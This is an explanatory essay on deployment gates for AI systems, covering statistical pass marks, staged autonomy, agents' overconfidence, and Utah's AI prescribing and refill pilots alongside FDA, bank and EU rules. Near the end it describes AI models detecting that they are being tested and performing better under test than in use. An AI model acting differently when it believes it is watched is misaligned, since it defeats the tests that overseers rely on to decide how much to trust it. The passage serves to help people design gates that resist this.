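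Staged autonomy means widening the AI's authority in steps. Each step depends on the results of the previous one and can be reversed. The invoice system might release payments under $500 for a month and then payments under $5,000. Live use can reveal problems that shadow running misses, and the early limits keep losses small. Holmström treats every step as a new decision that needs its own evidence. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing also work in stages.

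The company has to decide in advance when it will take authority back. Suppose clerks reprocess a random 200 of the AI's invoices each month without seeing its decisions, and the company suspends the system if they find ten or more errors. An AI that errs on 2% of invoices would trigger a suspension in fewer than 1% of months. If its error rate rose to 5%, it would trigger one in about 55% of months, so the company would usually catch the change within two months. The audit costs about $2,400 a month in clerks' time, and it also keeps the clerks in practice in case they have to take the work back.

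Chatrath and colleagues recommend recalculating from the old results if only costs or the required reliability have changed, and re-marking the saved outputs if the definition of success has changed. Only a change to the AI, its tools or the mix of cases requires a new run.

### How many clean cases are enough

An AI with an error rate of e gets n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is therefore

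upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug researchers use the "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has suffered. By this rule, 100 cases without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 3%, and 3,000 show that it is under 0.1%. A handful shows very little. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate that after ten approvals without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. Their company makes software for controlling AI agents, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

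At $1,000 an error, the invoice company needs to show an error rate below 3.1%, which takes about 3 / 0.031, or 97, invoices processed without an error. An AI that errs 5% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of passing. But an AI that errs 2% of the time, as often as the clerks, has only a 14% chance, and one that errs 1% of the time has a 38% chance. The gate prevents over-delegation, but it also rejects most of the systems that would save the company money.

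A larger test that allows some errors does much better. With each pass mark in this table, an AI with an error rate of 3.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Invoices tested | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the AI errs 5% of the time | If it errs 2% | If it errs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0 | 0.7% | 14% | 38% |
| 500 | 8 | Under 0.01% | 33% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 21 | Under 0.01% | 64% | Over 99% |
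| 2,000 | 49 | Under 0.01% | 93% | Over 99% |

The more errors a gate allows, the more test cases it needs. In *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

A company that handles 10,000 invoices a month can test an AI on 2,000 of them in about six days. That delay costs little compared with the $110,000 a month in savings the company would give up by rejecting an AI that errs 2% of the time.

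If the company can test only 97 invoices, it may do better with a lower standard. Suppose it thinks the AI's error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 5%. If it allows two errors instead of none, an AI with a 2% error rate passes 69% of the time, and one with a 5% rate passes 13% of the time. Approving an AI with the 5% rate loses $190,000 a month, but the average gain from using the gate still rises from about $7,000 a month to about $26,000. The test of 2,000 invoices would raise it to about $51,000. The usual demand for 95% confidence makes sense when a wrong approval does lasting harm, but it is too strict when the company can quickly reverse its decision.

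These calculations also assume that the AI gets only one attempt. In the scheme that Taneja and Weber describe, a counter adds up clean approvals and returns to zero whenever a person rejects an action. Even an unreliable AI can eventually pass such a test. One that errs on 5% of invoices would need to process about 2,900 on average to get 97 right in a row, which is nine days' work at this company. A gate that allows repeated attempts therefore needs a stricter pass mark or a limit on attempts.

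### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but an AI's errors often come in groups. If the system misreads one supplier's layout, it may get every invoice from that supplier wrong. Suppose a company tests 3,000 invoices from 30 suppliers and finds no errors. If the AI always gets a given supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, the company has effectively tested only 30 cases. The AI could still fail on up to about 10% of suppliers, whereas 3,000 independent cases would have put the limit at 0.1% of invoices. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend calculating confidence by patient, customer or site when several cases come from the same one. They also don't count repeated runs of the same case as new cases.

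Rare but severe errors may never come up in a test. If one invoice in 10,000 contains a certain kind of fraud, a random sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. The company can add examples of the frauds it knows about to the test. For failures that nobody has thought of, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers continue until they can put a low enough upper limit on the chance that the next case will bring a kind of failure they haven't seen. This limit doesn't measure how much damage such a failure would do.

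The sample may also come from different conditions than the AI will face once deployed. Taneja and Weber warn that a record of actions approved by a person shows how often the AI and the reviewer fail together, while the company wants to know how often the AI will fail without the reviewer. If the AI errs on 5% of invoices and clerks catch 80% of those errors, only 1% of payments will be wrong. If a manager mistook that 1% for the AI's own error rate and removed the clerks, wrong payments would rise to 5%.

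Finally, testers can't count errors they don't notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a finding of no harm. If the invoice company's testers notice only half of all errors, an AI that errs 5% of the time passes the 97-invoice test 8.6% of the time instead of 0.7%. The limit becomes roughly 3 / (n × share of errors noticed), so the company would need 194 clean invoices for the same limit. The company can estimate the share by planting known errors, as with reviewers.

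A gate can correct for some of these problems, but only if somebody looks for them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees about AI agents depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

### Letting the AI pass on the hard cases

An AI that fails the gate for a whole task may still pass it for part of the task, handling the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to people. At $1,000 an error, a system that errs on 5% of invoices costs $51 per invoice, compared with $32 for the clerks. If the system sends clerks the 20% of invoices it is least confident about and errs on only 2% of those it keeps, the average cost falls to $23.40, including the $1 the company spends on the AI's attempt at every invoice. But if the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it will still err on 5% of the invoices it keeps, and the average cost will be $47.40.

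A calibrated AI is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The image-recognition AI that Fügener and colleagues used came close, but language-model agents usually don't. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate the chance that their own solutions were correct.

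| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Better models have come out since then, but the problem remains. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success at computer tasks before starting. All of them were overconfident, by 13 to 41 points.

The method can still work if the AI is overconfident. A company can measure how often the AI is right when it reports 90% confidence and set its threshold to match. This only requires the AI to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases, although it is too high to read as a probability. Kaddour and colleagues found less support for this. In their test, a correct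 solution had a 51% to 58% chance of receiving a higher estimate than an incorrect one, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate raised this figure for Gemini and Claude, though the gains could be due to chance. It did not help GPT.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems with a complete gate of this kind. The systems answered 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and reported their confidence in each answer. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system. A clinician would review any answer that fell below it. The researchers then tested the fixed thresholds on the other half of the cases. To qualify, a system and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence.

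Without review, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. But GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases to qualify and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed a large difference in review costs. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with human review but still failed because the lower limit of that estimate was only 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and it qualified only when every case was sent to a person.

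No clinician reviewed these cases. The researchers assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which may be too optimistic, since they would receive the cases the AI found hardest. On the published figures, Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right about 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. A company that adopts such a policy should measure its reviewers' accuracy as well as its AI's.

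Too little testing can also keep a good system from doing much work. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) had one AI answer questions about financial reports and another score the answers. Human experts graded a sample, and the researchers used those grades to set the score an answer needed for release without review. They allowed at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. With few grades, the method released only 2.5% of answers on average. With many more, it released 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

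Cho and Sun also show that a higher score threshold doesn't guarantee fewer errors among the released answers, so a company has to test the exact threshold it plans to use. When their method tests many thresholds, it sets a stricter standard for each, so that a bad one is unlikely to pass by luck.

Training may make a model's stated confidence more useful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched its results. The model got better at predicting early in a task whether it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. The clearest results come from text-based simulations, so they are only early evidence that the same training would work for invoices.

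### Actions that nobody can undo

An AI with an excellent record may still need limits on irreversible actions. Suppose sending money to a fraudster's account would cost the company $1 million, and its clerks never make this mistake. If the AI saves $11 per case, the company could accept at most 11 such errors per million cases, and it would take about 273,000 cases without this error to show a rate that low. Staged autonomy offers less protection here because the first error may cause the full loss.

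The case for requiring a person's approval is strongest where a single error could be ruinous and the person is likely to catch it. Taneja and Weber conclude that an agent should never take certain actions alone, such as deleting data or changing who has access to a system, however clean its record. This is too strict as a general rule. People also make irreversible mistakes, and if they make them more often than the AI does, keeping the work with people does more harm. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an email as irreversible, but most wrong emails do little harm.

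A company can often make an AI system's actions reversible. If it waits a day before sending any payment the AI approves, clerks or an automated check can stop the wrong ones.

People may also want to approve an action for reasons other than accuracy. The students Pochampally and colleagues studied were unhappy when an agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success, a reaction the researchers call delegation regret. A test of error rates would not reveal it, because the objection is that nobody authorized the action.

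### Delegation contracts and levels of autonomy

Several recent proposals would specify in writing what an AI is authorized to do. Holmström recommends a delegation contract, an internal record with no legal force. The contract lists what the AI may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and call a person, who can suspend it, and which changes require a new approval. It also assigns the AI to one of three tiers. In the first, the AI only advises. In the second, it acts if specified checks succeed. In the third, it completes a defined class of routine work without prior approval.

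Holmström's example is an AI that answers billing questions. At the second tier, it may tell a customer the status of an invoice if it finds a complete match in the accounts. If the customer mentions hardship or fraud, it must hand the case to a person. It may never waive a fee. Holmström offers no data on whether companies that use such a contract make fewer mistakes, but the contract should at least make it harder for an AI's authority to grow without anyone deciding that it should. According to *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), most programming agents work under an unwritten contract made up of a prompt, access settings and people's reviewing habits.

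*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which an AI acts freely within a permitted range, asks when it reaches the edge, and refuses or hands over the work beyond it. The more serious the action, the more certain the AI must be that it has permission. This arrangement has the same weakness as passing on hard cases, since an overconfident AI will think it has permission when it doesn't.

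Other proposals define levels of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and asks the AI for help, while an observer can only watch the AI and switch it off. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice separate from the AI's ability, so a company can require a very capable agent to ask before every payment. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise argues that tests of ability should inform, but not determine, the level an organization allows.

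On the scale in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent at level three decides when to hand control back to a person. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) did not reach that level. They sent emails and managed files on their own but could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond their competence. A company with agents like these needs limits that don't depend on the AI's judgment, such as a cap on the size of a payment.

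Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers should renew the certificate whenever the agent or its environment changes. The certificate could show the invoice company that an agent asks for approval when it should, but the company would still have to find out how often the agent is right about the company's own invoices.

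A deployment gate isn't worth running for every use of AI. Holmström sees no need for a contract when someone uses AI to edit a memo and reviews the result. A gate that costs $20,000 to run pays for itself within a week if it lets a company hand over 10,000 invoices a month, saving $11 on each. For a branch office with 50 invoices a month, it would take about three years.

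## Deployment gates in medicine, banking and government

The invoice company can choose its own pass mark, or hand over the work without testing the AI. In medicine, banking and government, outside bodies set some of the rules for these decisions, and the rules vary widely in how much an organization must learn about an AI's errors before relying on it.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne

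In October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne without an office visit. Existing licensing rules would have prevented the pilot, so the state relaxed them for this one service in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement does not endorse the product. All parties must sign any change to the service, and the company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

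The AI in Utah's prescribing pilot can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It must block a request or pass it to a physician if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Supervision loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

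| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | The next 500 | Review the AI's decisions afterward, every day |
| 3 | All later patients | Check a sample every week |

The state office's schedule for pilots of this kind is slightly different. It requires two physicians to approve each prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews and finally monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

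Before a pilot can advance, physicians must have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's decisions, and the AI must have missed no "hard stops," the conditions that oblige it to refuse or refer a patient. The company must then apply to advance it. The AI office and the state's licensing division both have to approve these standards, and the office can end an agreement at any time. After a severe adverse event or a critical system failure, the company has 24 hours to tell the state, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

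This gate is weaker on independence, because Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The office says outside auditors will also check records of the AI's decisions, which reduces this concern.

### What 100 and 500 patients can show

If no harmful errors occur in 100 patients, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on their rate at about 3%. With 500 patients the limit is 0.6%, and errors rarer than these limits could easily go unnoticed.

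| How often the AI makes a harmful error | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The first stage should therefore catch an AI that often chooses the wrong treatment, but neither stage can rule out harm to one patient in a thousand. That risk may be acceptable for mild acne, where a mistake usually means irritated skin or a wasted month, but it would not be for a drug with a rare, fatal side effect.

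The hard stops are tested on far fewer patients than the total suggests. If one applicant in ten should trigger a stop, 100 applicants test the stops only about ten times. An AI that caught all ten cases could still be missing up to 26% of such cases in general. After 500 applicants with no misses, the limit would be about 6%. The state can easily lower it further by testing the software with invented patients, such as a pregnant applicant it should refuse. Neither method helps if a real patient gives a false answer that the physician also believes.

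The reliability of the 95% standard also depends on the number of cases. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier use. If the true agreement rate is 96%, the AI would have a 79% chance of meeting the standard on 100 patients. An AI with a true rate of 93%, which should fail, would have a 29% chance. On 500 patients, the chances would be about 89% for the first AI and 4% for the second. The office requires the 95% figure "across hundreds of cases," and the gate would lose much of its value if the office accepted a result from only the first hundred.

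Even a perfect measure of how often physicians agree with an AI does not measure the AI's accuracy, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it, and two competent physicians can disagree about the same patient. Utah has already encountered disagreement between physicians with an AI that renews prescriptions.

### The refill pilots

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. According to *Prescription Refills by AI?*, company data had shown the AI matching physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, a different task from renewing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that when physicians reviewed the AI's work over the first five months of the pilot, they agreed with 91% of the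 renewals it recommended.

Matching a treatment plan and approving a renewal are somewhat different measures, so the two figures don't show exactly how much worse the AI did. But anyone relying on the urgent care result would have expected about one disagreement in a hundred rather than nine. The state discovered the higher rate while a physician was still approving every renewal.

The results also include a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

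Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720, and neither physician supported about 22 of those renewals. It declined the other 280, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in about 87 of those. By this count, its more common mistake was referring patients to a doctor unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might well improve it, but the agreement rates so far come from the more cautious version, so a tuned version would need new evidence.

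The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, part of the 9% disagreement comes from ordinary differences of medical opinion, and a gate that requires much more agreement may reject an AI that is as good as a doctor. Utah's pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, may have this problem. The pilot requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 cases and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A physician whose colleagues agreed with 91% of their decisions would almost certainly fail the first test.

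Psychiatrists may agree more often about stable patients than doctors in general do about 191 different drugs, in which case 98% could be reasonable. Before setting a rate for the AI, the state could measure how often physicians agree by having two of them judge the same requests without seeing the AI's answer.

Doctors also opposed the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical board, who had learned of it only after the launch, called for its immediate suspension. The state refused, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer about the danger to patients at the time, but a weaker one about the board's exclusion, because outside doctors can best question a gate before anyone has settled its terms. The board only advises the state, but it now has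 a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office.

The state has since tightened the gate. Originally Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, and two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, have come off the list. The change matters because success with blood pressure pills is weak evidence about heart rhythm drugs. If there were ten equally common groups, each might have had only 25 cases under the old rule, and even with a perfect record, the error rate in any one group could have been as high as 11%. With 250 cases the limit is 1.2%.

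### Medical devices, banks and public agencies

Doctronic's plan to tune its AI shows why every gate needs a rule for how much a system can change before someone has to test it again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sets this limit with unusual precision through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer applying to sell an AI device can list the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change to what the device is for normally falls outside the plan.

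This gets improvements to patients sooner, and it stops the manufacturer from choosing an easier test after seeing the results. But the duty falls on the manufacturer, so a hospital that buys the device still has to find out how well it works on its own patients. Many hospitals using the Epic sepsis model did not know how well it worked on theirs.

Whether the Utah systems need the FDA's permission is unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raises the same question about prescription renewals. Utah says its agreements affect only state law and leave the FDA's authority untouched.

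American banks have had guidance on testing their models since 2011, when regulators issued SR 11-7. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps much of what makes a good deployment gate. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, examine it again before using it for a new purpose, and check vendors' products as well as its own. It should also have "effective challenge," meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to force a change.

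However, the guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving." It would apply to a bank that used a conventional statistical model to flag suspicious payments, but not to one that gave the same job to an AI agent, even if the possible losses were the same. The practical difference may be small, because the guidance is not binding and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies also plan to ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG.

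US federal agencies face a firmer gate for their own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies run, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. When an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system in advance under conditions like those it will face, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. The agency must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements. If officials had counted a scheme like Robodebt as AI, it would have fallen short of several of them.

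The European Union's AI Act makes the company that supplies a high-risk system responsible for most of the testing. The organization that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess its effects on people's rights before they first use it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

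| Gate | When it applies | Main evidence | Who decides | How authority changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah acne pilot | State rules would otherwise block the service | Agreement with physicians, no missed hard stops | AI office and licensing division | Widens in stages, narrows after a serious failure |
| FDA change control plan | A manufacturer plans to change an AI device | Tests described in advance | FDA accepts the plan, manufacturer carries it out | Listed changes go ahead without a new application |
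| US bank guidance | A bank adopts or extends a conventional model | Validation in proportion to the risk | The bank | The bank limits, adjusts or replaces the model |
| US federal agency rules | An AI decision seriously affects rights or safety | Advance testing and an impact assessment | The agency | The agency stops a use that doesn't comply |
| EU user duties | The AI Act classes the system as high-risk | Supplier's assessment, plus the user's monitoring | Supplier and user, under a regulator | The user suspends a system that presents a serious risk |

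Of these, only the Utah gate sets a numerical standard for one task and ties each increase in authority to it. The others must cover thousands of uses, so they require an organization to test a system but let it choose the pass mark. A manager under pressure to save money can comply with such a rule and still set the mark too low.

### How organizations get around a gate

Emergency exceptions can allow the use of the systems that most need checking. The bank guidance lets a bank with "an urgent business need" use a model before validation is finished, as long as the bank considers limits or closer monitoring. A federal agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would seriously obstruct critical work.

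The FDA's experience with COVID-19 antibody tests shows the risk of waiving review. In March 2020 the agency let companies sell these tests without its review, provided they had checked the tests themselves. Many inaccurate products reached the market, and in May the agency began requiring companies to apply for authorization. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy had been flawed. These tests were not AI, but the pressure to hurry was similar. A waiver is safer if it expires on a fixed date and permits only a small volume of work until then.

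Some organizations can avoid review by deciding that a rule doesn't apply to them. New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit if they use software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment in hiring. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and employers have wide discretion to decide that theirs doesn't substantially assist human judgment. The city can't tell from a missing audit which explanation is true, so it can't tell whether its gate is working. Requiring employers to publish their reasons for considering a tool exempt would make review harder to avoid.

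Elsewhere the review takes place but does very little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, requiring a doctor to make the final decision gave patients almost no protection. Utah's later stages rely on physicians to review the AI's decisions afterward, when the patient may already have the medicine and an objection means extra work. The state could ask how long each review takes and how often reviewers catch planted errors.

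If an AI detects that it is being tested, its test results may be misleading even if everyone involved is careful and honest. Some advanced models already output comments during safety tests that they may be in a test.

A system that detects a likely test may not behave differently in it. But if the invoice system erred on 1% of invoices when it detected a likely test and on 5% otherwise, it would almost certainly pass a gate that allows 49 errors in 2,000 invoices. In use, it would then lose the company $19 per invoice, at $1,000 an error. A larger test wouldn't help, since it would only measure the 1% rate more precisely.

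The best protection is to make the test and the work look the same to the AI. Shadow running on the day's incoming invoices does this better than testing on old ones, and the first stage of the Utah pilots does it with real patients. A system that picks an acne cream from a fixed list also has fewer ways to misbehave than an agent that can send messages and move money, so the problem is smaller for it.

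### Whether gates work, and what they cost

The best evidence that gates can stop bad products comes from drug trials. In 2017 the FDA described 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had looked promising in mid-sized trials but proved ineffective, unsafe or both in larger ones. Without the larger trials, some of them would probably have reached patients. The FDA chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often a gate prevents a mistake or how many good products it delays.

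For AI, the evidence is much thinner. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so this is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

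The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases. Checking safety first protects patients, but the decision to use an AI also depends on its benefits. An AI that makes a few more mistakes than a physician could still be worth using if it reaches people who would otherwise go without their medicine. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, examined the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechRepublic, she found meaningful safeguards but limited evidence from before the launch, and called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

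Companies complain that gates keep useful systems from people who need them. Matt Pavelle, another co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that obstacles to getting a prescription account for about 30% of the problem. Seven months into its partnership with Utah, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The stricter rule on medication groups will slow it further, because an uncommon drug may take years to reach 250 renewals.

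The delay is a smaller drawback than it sounds, because patients can get renewals through the AI during the first phase, while the company pays physicians to approve them. The gate postpones the saving in physicians' time and any expansion that depends on it. For uncommon drugs, the state could shorten the delay by pooling medications with similar risks instead of waiting for 250 cases of each.

Gates can also favor large firms, because much of the cost is the same regardless of size. Utah requires monthly reports, often several rounds of revisions, and either insurance or enough money to self-insure. If all this cost $100,000, it would come to $200 a patient for a company with 500 patients and $1 a patient for one with 100,000. Regulators can make allowances for size, and the bank guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But a small bank can lose just as large a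 share of its money to a faulty model.

In Utah the effect on small firms may be the opposite. The rules would have kept Nolla and Doctronic out of the market without an agreement, so the gate allowed them to enter. The state told its medical board that it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate, which suggests that the cost has not deterred many companies. It may be a bigger problem for the state, since a small office that has to check 40 companies' figures could end up approving them as a formality.
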